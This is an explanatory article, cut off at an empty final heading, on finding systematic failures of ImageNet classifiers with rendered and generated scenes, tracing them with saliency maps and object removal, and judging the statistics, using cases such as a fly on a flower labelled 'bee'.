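# Finding image classifier failures with generated scenes, and tracing them with saliency maps and object removal

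## What it means to search for a classifier's mistakes and explain them

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "fly", "bee" or "fountain". Its mistakes are hard to find and understand before anyone relies on it, because photographs of unusual situations are scarce and a wrong label comes with no explanation. Some researchers use an image generator, a program that turns chosen settings or a text prompt into a picture, to produce scenes whose content they know in advance. When the classifier mislabels a scene, they look for the part of the picture responsible by using saliency maps, which mark how much each region influenced the result, and by removing objects and running the classifier again.

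Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, found that a widely used classifier sometimes labels pictures of a fly sitting on a flower "bee", and does so far more often than for pictures of flies in general.

### From pixels to scores

To a computer, a colour picture is a grid of numbers. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value for each, which makes 150,528 numbers. A neural network passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous ones, and ends with a much shorter list of features that summarises the picture. In ResNet-50, a fifty-layer network that many of the experiments use, this list has 2,048 entries. The last layer then computes one score for every label. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features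 Everywhere*, write the score of label k for a picture x as a weighted sum, which in slightly simplified notation is

sₖ(x) = Σⱼ wₖⱼ φⱼ(x) + bₖ

where φⱼ(x) is the j-th feature of the picture, wₖⱼ is the weight that connects this feature to label k, and bₖ is a constant. Technical papers call the score a logit. It can be any number, positive or negative, and the classifier's answer is the label with the highest one.

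A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum over all labels i makes the results add up to one. The formula does not ensure that labels with a probability of 0.9 are right nine times out of ten, even though the results look like degrees of confidence.

The margin, which is the score of the wrong label minus the score of the true one, is more useful than a probability for studying a particular mistake. For the fly on the flower, it is s(bee) − s(fly), which is positive when "bee" scores higher. Dividing one softmax expression by the other cancels the sum and leaves p(bee)/p(fly) = exp(margin), so the margin depends only on these two labels. A probability also depends on the scores of all the other labels. Suppose "bee" scores 9, "fly" scores 7 and every other label is negligible.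 The probability of "bee" is then about 0.88. If someone edits the picture so that "daisy" also scores 9 while the scores for "bee" and "fly" stay the same, the probability of "bee" drops to about 0.47, but the margin is still 2.

The margin is also a weighted sum of features, with the weights w(bee)ⱼ − w(fly)ⱼ. A feature that supports both labels equally, as wings might, cancels out. This suits the way people ask for explanations. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) draw on social science research to argue that a request for an explanation usually implies an alternative, and that "Why is this image categorized as A, not B?" is a clearer question than "Why A?".

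### ImageNet

Most of the experiments test classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from the web. The usual version, ImageNet-1k, has 1,000 labels from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. It contains 1,281,167 training images, plus 50 validation images and 100 test images for each label (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The organisers kept the labels of the test images secret, so researchers normally measure accuracy on the 50,000 validation images, and "the ImageNet test set" in a paper often means these. The labels cover animals unevenly. There are 120 for breeds of dog, while Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, counted only 27 for insects, nearly all as broad as "ant" or "dragonfly".

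Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) report in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that top-1 accuracy is still the most common measure in visual recognition. It is the share of images for which the model's highest-scoring label matches the official one. EVA-02, the strongest of the ten models they compared, scored 91.3%. When they relabelled the whole validation set, they found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the images needed several labels, and 3.8% of the images showed nothing on the label list.

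This is far from the 99.7% precision that Russakovsky and colleagues reported after checking 1,500 images by hand. Part of the gap probably comes from how the labels were collected. As Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) explain in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, the paid workers saw one proposed label and only had to confirm that the object was there, without seeing similar labels that might fit better. Some labels also overlap, such as "laptop" and "notebook".

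An apparent mistake by a classifier may be a mistake in the official label. Luccioni and Rolnick had experts examine the wild animals in ImageNet and found many errors among insects and their relatives, including in 60% of the images labeled "centipede". The term "failure case" therefore covers only images that the classifier labels wrongly and whose true label is clear to a person. A misclassified image of a housefly on a daisy qualifies, but one of a hoverfly may not, because hoverflies are flies with the stripes of a bee.

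### What accuracy leaves out

Because accuracy is an average, a classifier can score well overall and still mislabel one kind of image almost every time. Suppose two of the fifty validation photographs of flies show the insect on a flower, and a classifier labels both "bee". These errors lower its accuracy on flies by four percentage points, but lower its accuracy over the whole validation set by only 0.004 points, which is too small to notice. A systematic failure is a describable kind of image, such as a fly on a flower, on which the classifier errs more often than on the label as a whole.

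The real case is harder to spot than the invented one. When Wiles and colleagues ran their ResNet-50 on ImageNet's own test photographs and counted only gross errors, they found no fly labelled "bee". But fifty photographs of flies are too few to rule out the mistake. A classifier that errs on 5.8% of images still has about a one in twenty chance of making no errors on fifty.

More photographs from the same source would be of limited help, because they tend to repeat the same situations. Kisel and colleagues found that 34 of the 50 validation images for "planetarium" show the same building in Buenos Aires. A classifier could do well on that label by recognising the building.

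A spurious cue is an image feature that went with a label in training but does not define it. Ordinary training rewards correct labels and does not restrict how the network arrives at them. If bees in the training photographs usually sit on flowers and flies usually don't, the network can treat petals as evidence for "bee", and it will score well on any test set with the same pattern. Researchers also call these cues shortcuts, and they call reliance on them the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the posture of the person asking. Neuhaus and colleagues cite a pneumonia detector that worked badly at new hospitals because the network had learned to identify the hospital an X-ray came from.

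Not every such cue does damage, since people use context too. Neuhaus and colleagues call a cue harmful when it is enough to produce the label without the object. They describe two ways in which this happens:

- The label spreads to scenes that contain only the cue. Feeders appear in many of ImageNet's hummingbird photographs, and classifiers label a feeder with no bird on it "hummingbird".
- Two labels share a cue, and the one with more training examples of it wins. Flowers go with both hummingbirds and bees, and hummingbird feeders have flower-like parts. Some pictures of bees on a feeder come out as "hummingbird".

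A fly labeled "bee" because of a flower would belong to the second kind. In 2022 Neuhaus and colleagues searched all 1,000 labels using a ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny pixel changes, and found 322 spurious cues across 233 labels. They then collected web photographs that showed a cue without its object, and four other ImageNet classifiers made the same errors on them.

Newer models still depend on surroundings to some degree. In 2026 Volkov and colleagues cropped every labelled object in the validation images to a tight rectangle and classified each crop separately. The accuracy of EVA-02 fell from 91.4% on whole images to 58.0%, while that of Gemma 4, a general model for text and images, fell from 75.4% to 59.7%. Loss of context explains only part of the drop. Many of the crops are small, and Volkov and colleagues suspect that classifiers trained on full photographs are less accurate on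 small, tightly cropped objects whatever the background.

### A different kind of error

An adversarial perturbation is another way to make a classifier fail. It alters the pixels of an existing image by an amount too small for a person to notice, yet the classifier gives the image a different label. Given an image x, an attacker looks for a pattern δ whose size stays within a limit ε and for which x + δ gets a wrong label. A typical limit lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. An altered picture of a fly still looks like the original, and the added pattern usually looks like noise.

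An adversarial image is an original image changed by a tiny amount, whereas the fly on the flower is a scene a photographer could come across in any garden. The scene can also be described in words, so one can make a hundred more pictures that fit the description and see whether the error returns. A recognisable scene like this can cause a failure without an attacker, while adversarial perturbations are mainly a concern where somebody wants the classifier to fail.

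### How a program makes a picture

This research uses three kinds of generator, and each lets the experimenter vary some factors of a scene, such as the background, the pose or the presence of an object.

A renderer takes a three-dimensional description of shapes, surface materials, lights and a camera, and calculates how much light of each colour reaches the camera at every pixel. Video games and animated films use the same technique. The experimenter can set each property of the scene directly.

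A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The first turns a latent, a vector of random numbers, into an image, and the second learns to distinguish these images from real photographs. This competition trains the first network to produce more convincing images. After training, only the first network is needed to generate images, and changing the latent changes the image.

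A text-to-image diffusion model is trained to predict the random noise that its developers have added to captioned pictures. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time over many steps, guided by the text prompt at each step. Wiles and colleagues used Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen, which are both diffusion models.

### Four steps from a wrong label to its cause

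The experimenter first generates many pictures of flies, runs the classifier on them and looks for a description, such as "on a flower", of pictures that the classifier gets wrong more often than pictures of flies in general. The description can come from a person, a program that writes captions for the failures, or an algorithm that steers the generator toward errors. Wiles and colleagues point out that such a search can show that failures exist but can't prove that there are none.

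The experimenter then checks that the failure is real. A text-to-image model asked for a fly on a flower may have drawn a bee, in which case the classifier was right. The image may also contain a flaw that no camera would produce. People can inspect the pictures, and the experimenter can test the classifier on images from other generators and on real photographs of flies on flowers.

The third step is attribution, or assigning the classifier's output to parts of the image. A saliency map might show that the petals influence the score for "bee" the most. An ablation tests this more directly. The experimenter removes the flower, fills the gap with plausible background and measures the margin again. If the margin falls from positive to negative, the label has changed back from "bee" to "fly".

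The last step is to test the attribution, because a saliency map can look convincing and still be wrong, and the pixels that replace a removed object can also affect the score. Experimenters can plant a fault by training a classifier so that a particular object triggers a particular label, then check whether the method identifies that object.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose all of this has gone well, and removing the flower from one picture changes the label from "bee" to "fly". This shows that the flower affected the score for that image, but not that the classifier follows a rule like "an insect on a flower is a bee", which would have to hold for every image it might receive. Mucsányi and colleagues call explanations of single cases local and explanations of the whole system global. They regard global explanations as often out of reach for large neural networks, because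 no simple formula reproduces what such a network does for all inputs.

The single picture is consistent with several rules. Flowers might raise the score for "bee" in every image, only when the insect is small or out of focus, or only when the petals are yellow. Distinguishing these rules requires many pictures in which the flower, the focus and the colour vary separately. Pictures of flowers with no insect would also help show whether flowers alone are enough to produce the label "bee".

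The reverse inference fails too, because a high failure rate over thousands of generated images of flies on flowers is good evidence of a general tendency but doesn't identify the cause of any one failure. Adding "on a flower" to a prompt can also change the insect's size, its pose and the light. In a given picture, striped shadows on the fly's back may have contributed more to the error than the petals did.

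## Choosing what generates the images and what may vary

Adding "on a flower" to a prompt can also change the fly's size and the lighting, so the choice of generator affects how well an experimenter can separate the possible causes of a classifier's mistake.

Two factors are entangled when changing one also changes the other. Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, wrote a program that draws coloured shapes in several styles and deliberately entangled style with size. The "rough" style makes a shape 30% larger, and the "sketchy" style makes it 21% smaller. A network that does badly on sketchy shapes might therefore have trouble with the lines or just with small objects. Sarkar could detect the entanglement afterwards with a statistical test, but a generator that varies the factors independently avoids the problem.

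Photographs also usually differ in several ways at once, because each one shows a different object in a different place. For *PUG* (2023), researchers at Meta and in Montréal used the Unreal Engine, a program for making video games, to place each of 70 animals in the same 64 environments. If a classifier labels the same elephant correctly on a road and wrongly in a museum, the change of surroundings caused the error.

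### Four kinds of generator

A renderer offers the most direct control over single factors. The true label is also certain, because an image labelled "mug" contains a mug that somebody put there, although a person may be unable to recognise it from below. The main drawback is that someone has to buy, scan or build a 3D model of each object. Rendering time then depends on how accurately the program calculates the light. In *PUG*, the Unreal Engine took about one second to render an image of 512 by 512 pixels, and 64 graphics cards produced about 200,000 images in an hour.

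Using a faster renderer or reusing rendered scenes can save time. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), a collection of 105,500 artificial traffic sign images, rendered every image with both a path tracer and a rasteriser. A path tracer follows light as it bounces around the scene, while a rasteriser projects surfaces onto the image and approximates the lighting. The robustness tests used only the rasteriser because its speed made it possible to try more configurations. The simulator in *VisionSIM* (2026) renders the scene and simulates the camera in separate steps, so a user can change the camera settings without rendering the scene again.

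A procedural scene program assembles pictures from simple rules, for example by drawing a few shapes on a patterned background. One of Sarkar's programs makes 128 by 128 pixel scenes with three objects and records which object each pixel belongs to. It varies six factors, including the direction of the light and the complexity of the background. Such images are easy to produce and their factors are independent by design, but they look so unlike photographs that they reveal little about a classifier trained on ImageNet. They are more useful for checking an analysis method on a small network with a deliberately introduced fault.

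The numbers in a GAN's latent vector don't come with descriptions of what they control. Changing one may alter the pose, colour and background together, so the experimenter first has to find out which changes in the vector produce which changes in the image. Some GANs also take a label as input, but the image doesn't always match it.

Text-to-image models need no 3D models and can attempt any scene someone can describe, but they follow instructions unreliably. In *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline* (2023), Boreiko, Hein and Metzen asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 for a blue sports car, rotated by 50 degrees, in the centre of a grey background. The angle was wrong and differed from image to image, the edge of the picture cut off part of the car, and in one case the car and the background had swapped colours. Newer models follow instructions better but still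 make such errors. Sarkar still describes diffusion models as more realistic than procedural programs but worse at separating factors. *PoseDreamer* (2026), which generates pictures of people in chosen poses, needed a specially trained model to make the body match the requested pose.

| Generator | Control over one factor | Certainty of the true label | Realism | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renderer | Direct | High | Good with detailed 3D models, though still different from photographs | A 3D model for every object, then about a second or more per image |
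| Procedural program | Direct, for the few factors it has | Complete | Low | Very low |
| GAN | Indirect, through the latent | Moderate | High for the kinds of image it was trained on | Low once trained |
| Text-to-image model | Loose, through the prompt | Moderate; someone has to check the images | High | Seconds per image, no 3D models |

### A test program built on a renderer

Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), in *3DB*, developed software that automates tests with rendered scenes. It uses Blender, a free 3D graphics program, and an experiment has five steps:

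1. The user collects 3D models of objects that the classifier should recognise, and environments to put them in. Each 3D model is a mesh, a surface of small flat faces, with an image called a texture wrapped around it.
2. The user chooses the controls, which are the factors that 3DB may vary. Some change the scene before rendering, such as rotation, zoom or a new texture. Others change the finished image, for instance by blurring it.
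3. The user picks a search policy, which decides which combinations to render. It can work through a regular grid, draw combinations at random or follow an algorithm of the user's own.
4. The user loads the classifier.
5. 3DB renders the scenes, runs the classifier on each one and logs the settings with the result. A dashboard displays the accuracy by object, environment and control.

The controls should be changes that do not affect the true label, because otherwise a changed prediction would not be an error. The choice of controls also limits which failures the search can find. For example, if nobody includes the colour of the light, a search with 3DB will not reveal that the classifier fails under orange street lamps. The log lets the user reuse the images by sorting the same set by zoom and later by background.

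Scenes with complex backgrounds took about 15 seconds each to render. Leclerc and colleagues still rendered around 100 images per second by spreading the work over many processor cores, so about 1,500 images were in progress at any moment.

They tested a ResNet-18 on 3D models of objects from 16 ImageNet classes. This classifier is a smaller relative of ResNet-50 and has an accuracy of 69.8% on the ImageNet validation images. First they rendered each object in an easy pose on a plain white background. The classifier recognised the mug in only 13.4% of these renders, compared with 42% of ImageNet's photographs of mugs. For the bowl, the figures were 17.5% and 84%. Other objects were easier as renders, such as the baseball, which the classifier recognised in every render but only 66% of the photographs.

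These differences make accuracy on photographs a poor baseline for a test with renders. To measure the effect of a new background, the experimenter should compare the render with another render of the same object. The differences don't necessarily mean that the renders look artificial. They may arise because fifty photographs show many different mugs, often in cluttered rooms, while all the renders show one mug, so any peculiarity of its shape affects every image.

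### Backgrounds, and why factors have to vary together

Leclerc and colleagues then placed the 16 objects in 20 environments at random positions, angles and sizes. Average accuracy in an environment called "gray pier" was a fifth of that in "factory yard". Accuracy also depended much more on the background for the orange and the lemon than for the tennis ball.

They also put the mug in 408 environments. The classifier did best against skies, fields and mountains and worst in buildings and cities, although one might expect a classifier that uses context to do best indoors, where people keep mugs. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that clutter is the reason, and found that accuracy tended to be lower against backgrounds with more edges. Some backgrounds also led the classifier to name objects that weren't there, such as "traffic light", its second most common answer on a pavement.

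Clutter may not be the whole explanation. The backgrounds in this experiment were panoramic photographs that also lit the scene, so moving the mug from a field to an office changed the light on the mug as well as the scene behind it. A renderer can vary the lighting and background separately, but only if the user sets up the scene that way.

Changing one factor at a time can miss failures that depend on a combination of factors. At a zoom factor of two, the classifier was generally very accurate on the orange, but it failed at that zoom in one well-lit mountain scene. Testing every zoom level on one ordinary background, and then every background at one ordinary zoom level, could have missed this failure because it needs that zoom and that background together.

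Testing every combination quickly requires a lot of images and rendering time. One of the *PUG* collections contains all combinations of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera angles, which makes 215,040 images. Another has 724 objects from 151 ImageNet classes and more factors, including 18 camera orientations, 18 object orientations and 7 light intensities. It varies one factor at a time, so it needed only 88,328 images. Rendering all combinations would have produced about 6.6 billion images and taken more than three years on the researchers' 64 graphics cards.

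The smaller design is still useful for comparing factors. A ResNet-50 with 81.5% accuracy on the ImageNet validation images had 29.5% accuracy when the background varied, 27.0% when the texture varied and 13.6% when the light varied. These lower accuracies may be partly due to the renders themselves, as with the mug, and not just to the changes.

### Textures

Leclerc and colleagues also wrapped eight objects in seven animal skins, producing, for example, a teapot with zebra stripes. They started from images that the ResNet-18 had labelled correctly with the original texture. Each skin reduced accuracy by 90 to 95%, and the new label usually fitted the skin better than the object. The pitcher was an exception, as it was most often labelled "vase". Leclerc and colleagues suspect that the vases in the training photographs vary so much in texture that the classifier had to rely on their shape.

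This agreed with a 2019 experiment in which Geirhos and colleagues merged the shape of one object with the texture of another and found that ImageNet classifiers mostly labelled the result by its texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) question whether these classifiers depend mainly on texture. They point out that the textures in the merged images also carried colours and pieces of outline and filled the background, so the experiment did not separate texture from other cues.

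Burgert and colleagues weakened one kind of cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. They took 800 images, most of which a ResNet-50 had labelled with high confidence. When they smoothed away the fine texture, the ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut the images into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the squares, which destroys the shapes of small parts, it kept 28%. People kept 76% under the same shuffling, and a ResNet-50 trained with more recent methods kept 62%.

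The two results are compatible because a zebra skin on a teapot adds strong evidence for a wrong label, whereas smoothing only removes some evidence for the right one. The 3DB test avoids one of the problems that Burgert and colleagues describe, since the skin covers only the object. But the skin changes colour and pattern together, so the test can't show which of them misled the classifier.

### Searching over poses

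In the 3DB experiments, accuracy depended strongly on an object's orientation, except for balls and other symmetrical objects. Accuracy on the mug fell when its inside was visible, so Leclerc and colleagues tested whether the drink in it mattered.

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) focused on object orientation in *Strike (with) a Pose*. They bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 best, all of objects from traffic scenes, such as a school bus and a fire truck. They placed each object on a plain background in the average colour of ImageNet's images, so that the classifier could not use the surroundings as a clue. Their main classifier, Google's Inception-v3, was 77.45% accurate on ImageNet and 83.23% accurate on renders from ordinary viewpoints, so rendering alone did not make the objects hard to recognise.

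They then rotated each object at random around all three axes and moved it to random positions in front of the camera. For the median object, Inception-v3 classified only 3.09% of these images correctly. Alcorn and colleagues also started from poses that the classifier had labelled correctly and varied one setting at a time to find the smallest change that caused an error. This was typically about 8 degrees for tilting the object forwards or backwards and 2 pixels for moving it sideways.

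The figure of 3.09% depends partly on the range of random positions, which included places far from the camera, where the object is small. Most of the correct answers came from nearby positions. Some of the images would be hard for people too, so they don't all count as failure cases. Tests on AlexNet, an older network, give little evidence that the classifiers share weaknesses. AlexNet mislabelled 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 mislabelled with high confidence, but it also mislabelled 99.67% of random poses.

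Mistakes were so common that random search found plenty of them. It is harder to find a pose that produces one particular wrong label. Alcorn and colleagues wrote this task as

w* = argmax_w fₜ(R(w; φ))

where w holds the position and rotation of the object, φ holds everything that stays fixed, such as the texture and the light, R is the renderer, and fₜ is the classifier's probability for the wrong label t. The aim is to find the pose w* with the highest probability for that label.

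They compared three methods, all of which started from the best of a batch of random poses and ran for 100 steps. Random search simply tried new poses at promising distances. The second method estimated the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the pose. It did this by rendering the object at two slightly different values of each setting and comparing the results:

∂L/∂wᵢ ≈ [L(wᵢ + h/2) − L(wᵢ − h/2)] / h

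Here L is a loss that falls as the probability of the target label rises, and h is a step of 0.001. The third method used a differentiable renderer, which lets a program calculate the gradient directly.

For each object, the targets were the 50 wrong labels that had come up most often. In the median case, random search reached the target in 78% of attempts and the estimated gradients reached it in 92%. However, estimating the gradients took 18 renders per step, compared with one for random search, because it involved nine numbers, with a sine and a cosine for each angle. The differentiable renderer's success rate was 32%, although Alcorn and colleagues warn that this figure is not directly comparable. The renderer's images were of lower quality and its gradients were noisy.

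There is still a choice between a realistic renderer and one that supplies gradients. Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025) write in *UNDREAM* that the photorealistic simulators developers use to test driving systems are not differentiable. Their software links such a simulator to a differentiable renderer.

Newer classifiers recognize rotated objects better. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, cite a failure rate of 14.5% on random rotations for a large EfficientNet. That test didn't move the objects as Alcorn and colleagues did, so the difference between the two numbers doesn't measure progress. Ollikka and colleagues also asked people and models to choose between two labels for rotated objects. People were right 98.9% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general model for text and images, 97.7%. The best of five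 pure image classifiers reached 70.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Almost half of the rotated images were ones the EfficientNet had got wrong, which may have put similar networks at a disadvantage. On the others, the best classifier scored 82%.

### Combining control with realism

Leclerc, Salman and colleagues list the need for good 3D models as a limitation in the 2022 conference version of *3DB*. Boreiko and colleagues tried to control the scene without such models. Their pipeline, SCROD, passes an image through several generative models, each controlling one factor. They made it to test object detectors, programs that find and label the objects in an image, and it works with cars.

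SCROD starts from an ordinary side-view photograph of a car. One model cuts out the car, and another repaints it in a new colour while following its edges. A third turns the car to a chosen angle, and a fourth sharpens the result. The program then shrinks the car and moves it into place, and a last model paints a street or a beach around it. Boreiko and colleagues report times for the separate stages that add up to about 50 seconds on a fast graphics card.

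In the last stage, a standard inpainting model often extended the car beyond its outline, so changing the background also changed the object. Boreiko and colleagues reduced this problem by training the model further on nearly 20,000 street and everyday photographs with the objects already cut out.

One detector labelled a purple coupé on a foggy street "suitcase" in all 16 versions of the background, but labelled all 16 correctly after Boreiko and colleagues turned the car by 10 degrees. They argue that the generator can't be to blame for errors that occur mainly in one detector, since a badly drawn car should confuse the others too. This is reasonable for the cases they describe, but they picked those cases because the other detectors did better on them. For a black sports car on a blue background, seen from one end, all five detectors failed in at least 83% of the images, with answers that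 included "kite" and "giraffe".

Several projects from 2026 start from a 3D scene and use a generative model to make it look like a photograph. *GeRM* (2026) explains that a renderer can calculate the light correctly and still produce an artificial-looking image, because the digital scene lacks the irregular detail of real things. Its model adds this detail, guided by a text prompt and the renderer's data about the surfaces. Training an image generator on renders can also give control over shape and viewpoint, but Sobol, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Realiz3D*, found that this often makes the generator's images less realistic. They train on both renders and photographs, and teach the model to treat the look, rendered or photographic, as a separate setting. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) uses a generative model to remove the blur and ghost images that appear in driving simulators built from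 camera recordings when the virtual camera leaves the recorded route.

A hybrid is useful only to the extent that it preserves the original scene. In *NeuralSRender* (2026), a video diffusion model repaints a simulator's output using the scene's colours, depth and edges. Its geometric error was 0.0324 with all three as guides, compared with 0.0401 to 0.0602 with only one. Because some error remains, anyone who uses such images to test a classifier has to check that the repainting did not change the object. A changed outline could cause a mistake that the experimenter blames on the background.

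### Matching the generator to the question

The choice of generator depends on how much the experimenter already suspects. For an open-ended search for the classifier's failures, a text-to-image model is the best start because it covers scenes for which nobody has a 3D model. It offers only loose control over the image, but this matters less at this stage, as long as someone looks at the pictures. A GAN also works for a narrow subject such as faces, where small steps through the latent space produce small changes in the image.

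Control matters more than variety when the goal is to test whether a particular factor causes the error, so a renderer is the better choice. The experimenter should vary that factor and any others that might change its effect. A procedural program is enough if the classifier can be a small network trained for the purpose. A hybrid makes sense when the question concerns an exact angle or size and the classifier performs poorly on plain renders.

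For the fly on the flower, this means using two generators in turn. Images from a text-to-image model can show that the classifier often labels flies on flowers as "bee". To test whether the flower causes the error, the experimenter can render the same fly with and without it, keeping the pose and lighting fixed, and then repeat the comparison at other sizes and angles.

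## Finding failures by sampling images and describing them

An experimenter who suspects that flowers mislead a classifier can use a text-to-image model to generate flies on flowers. Coming up with the description "on a flower" is harder without that suspicion. Wiles and colleagues derived it automatically, starting from a prompt that mentions only the fly.

### From a plain prompt to a short description

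For the fly, the plain prompt is "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)." The opening words steer Imagen away from drawings, and "insect," which comes from WordNet, distinguishes the animal from a fishing fly. Imagen generates pictures from this prompt, and the classifier labels each one.

Wiles and colleagues counted an error only if none of the classifier's three highest-scoring labels was the true label or shared its parent (the next broader category) in WordNet. They chose this rule because confusing two similar breeds of dog matters little. A picture of a fly counts as an error if the top three labels are "bee", "ant" and "daisy", but not if "fly" comes third.

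They then sorted the errors by wrong label, so that flies labelled "bee" formed one set, and grouped pictures with similar features within each set. The clustering is optional and mainly saves computation. Bad clustering can hide a failure but can't create a false one, because every description still has to pass its own test.

Next, a captioning model called Flamingo describes the pictures. Its prompt includes three example photographs with handwritten captions made of short sentences about the subject, its position and the background. Flamingo has to continue the plain prompt, so every caption contains the true label. For a cluster A, a program splits the captions into sentences and builds a joint caption from them. It picks the j-th sentence by the rule

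sⱼ = argmaxₛ ∏ₓ P(s₁, …, sⱼ₋₁, s | x, y)

where the product runs over all pictures x in the cluster, y is the true label, and P is the probability that Flamingo gives to the caption so far. At each step, the program adds the sentence that makes the caption fit the whole cluster best. One caption for flies had four such sentences, which together described a sharp fly on a yellow flower against a blurred green background.

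Imagen then generates new pictures from the caption. The description z counts as a discovered failure if the classifier errs on them more often than on pictures from the plain prompt:

P(f(x) ≠ y | z, y) > P(f(x) ≠ y | y)

Here f(x) is the label the classifier gives to picture x. To study one wrong label, such as "bee", the experimenter replaces "f(x) ≠ y" with "f(x) = bee" on both sides.

The last step shortens the caption. The program tests each sentence alone with the plain prompt, keeps the most promising one and tries dropping its adjectives. For example, "It is on a yellow flower" became "it is on a flower".

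### Three failures of a ResNet-50

Wiles and colleagues picked three ImageNet labels at random and chose a wrong label for each by hand. For every prompt, they generated pictures until the ResNet-50 had given 20 of them that wrong label.

| Prompt | Any error | Chosen wrong label | Pictures generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 0.48% | 0.0014% "bee" | 1.4 million |
| Fly, "it is on a flower" | 4.11% | 0.72% "bee" | 2,800 |
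| Crayfish | 0.93% | 0.00047% "chainlink fence" | 4.3 million |
| Crayfish, "it is in a net" | 6.31% | 1.73% "chainlink fence" | 1,200 |
| Persian cat | 0.11% | 0.00022% "snow leopard" | 9.1 million |
| Persian cat, "the background is green" | 0.64% | 0.0032% "snow leopard" | 625,000 |

Adding the flower made the label "bee" 497 times as frequent, and adding the net made "chainlink fence" 3,721 times as frequent. The ratios are large mainly because the errors are so rare without the added sentence. The classifier labels a plain picture of a fly "bee" about once in 70,000 times, and with the flower still only about once in 140. Roughly five out of six errors on the flower pictures are other labels.

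The rates also don't predict how often the classifier would fail on photographs taken in a garden. The same ResNet-50 erred on 8% of ImageNet's test photographs of flies, compared with 0.48% of generated ones. Wiles and colleagues think the generator may draw more typical pictures than people take. The rates are better suited to comparing one prompt with another. In pictures from other generators or an image search, the classifier also made more of these errors when the fly was on a flower or the crayfish was in a net.

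A search can miss the description with the highest failure rate, as it did for Persian cats. When Wiles and colleagues tried a description of their own, cats walking in the snow, the ResNet-50 classified 0.016% of the pictures as "snow leopard", five times the rate for the green background, and its overall error rate rose to 8.15%. A caption can only mention snow if some of the misclassified pictures contain it, and the plain prompt rarely produces a Persian cat in the snow.

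They also ran the search on 36 other pairs of labels, this time counting only errors in the top label. Adding "It is flying" to the description of a robin raised the rate of "hummingbird" labels from 0.0032% to 7.35%. White envelopes with a red dot were classified as "ping-pong ball" in 75% of cases, compared with 1.04% for envelopes in general. The effect was much smaller for a bee flying against a black background, which was only about twice as likely as an ordinary bee to be classified as a "rock crab".

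Two vision transformers, a newer type of network than ResNet-50, mislabeled flies as bees much less often. With the flower in the prompt, ViT-B/32 labeled 0.023% of images "bee" and ViT-B/8 labeled 0.0027%. These rates were still 114 and 13.5 times the rates without the flower. The results date from 2022 and 2023.

### How precise the rates are

If each of N pictures has the same small chance p of producing the error, the number of errors will be about Np, with a standard deviation of about √(Np). Dividing the second by the first gives the relative error:

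√(Np) / (Np) = 1 / √(Np)

With 20 errors, the relative standard error is 1/√20, or about 22%, so the rate of 0.72% for flies on flowers has a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points. Stopping at the twentieth error instead of after a fixed number of pictures gives nearly the same precision, but it makes the estimate about 5% too high on average because the sampling always ends on an error.

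This stopping rule gives every row of the table the same relative precision, however rare the error. But finding 20 errors takes about 20/p pictures, where p is the error rate, which is why the plain prompts needed millions. Halving the relative error in the estimated rate would take four times as many pictures.

A ratio of two such rates is less certain than either rate alone because the errors in both contribute. Two relative errors of 22% combine to √(0.22² + 0.22²), or about 32%, so the 95% interval for the factor of 497 runs from roughly 270 to 920. The effect is large even at the low end of that interval.

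Wiles and colleagues repeated the measurement ten times for the fly, stopping each run after 10 errors. The theoretical standard deviation is 1/√10 of the average, or 32%. The ten runs averaged 0.58% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, or 26% of the average, which fits the prediction well for so few runs. A statistical test comparing these runs with ten runs of the plain prompt gave a p-value of 0.00015, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the flower had no effect.

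### Choosing the best of many descriptions

The search tests many captions and reports the ones with the highest failure rates, which favours captions whose rates are high by chance. Suppose 100 captions have no effect, and each gets enough pictures for 20 errors on average. The highest count will typically be about 32, so that caption will seem to raise the failure rate by 60%. More than 40 of the 100 will seem to satisfy the inequality, because it requires only a higher rate, with no minimum difference.

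This kind of luck can't explain a factor of 497, but it could explain much of a factor of two. The bee misclassified as a rock crab is therefore weaker evidence than the fly misclassified as a bee.

The simplest remedy is to measure the winning caption again on new pictures, so that any luck that helped it win does not affect the second estimate. The ten repeated runs for the fly do this, because Wiles and colleagues generated new pictures for them.

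Another remedy is to require stronger evidence when testing more captions. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual p-value threshold, 0.05, by the number of tests, so with 100 captions a result needs a p-value below 0.0005. The less strict Holm–Bonferroni method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/100, the second with 0.05/99 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. Sarkar used this method when testing which scene factors affected a network, and measured the network's final accuracy on a separate set of images.

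Neither remedy helps with captions that nobody tested. They reduce false discoveries, while the Persian cat in the snow was a missed one.

### Whether other classifiers make the same mistakes

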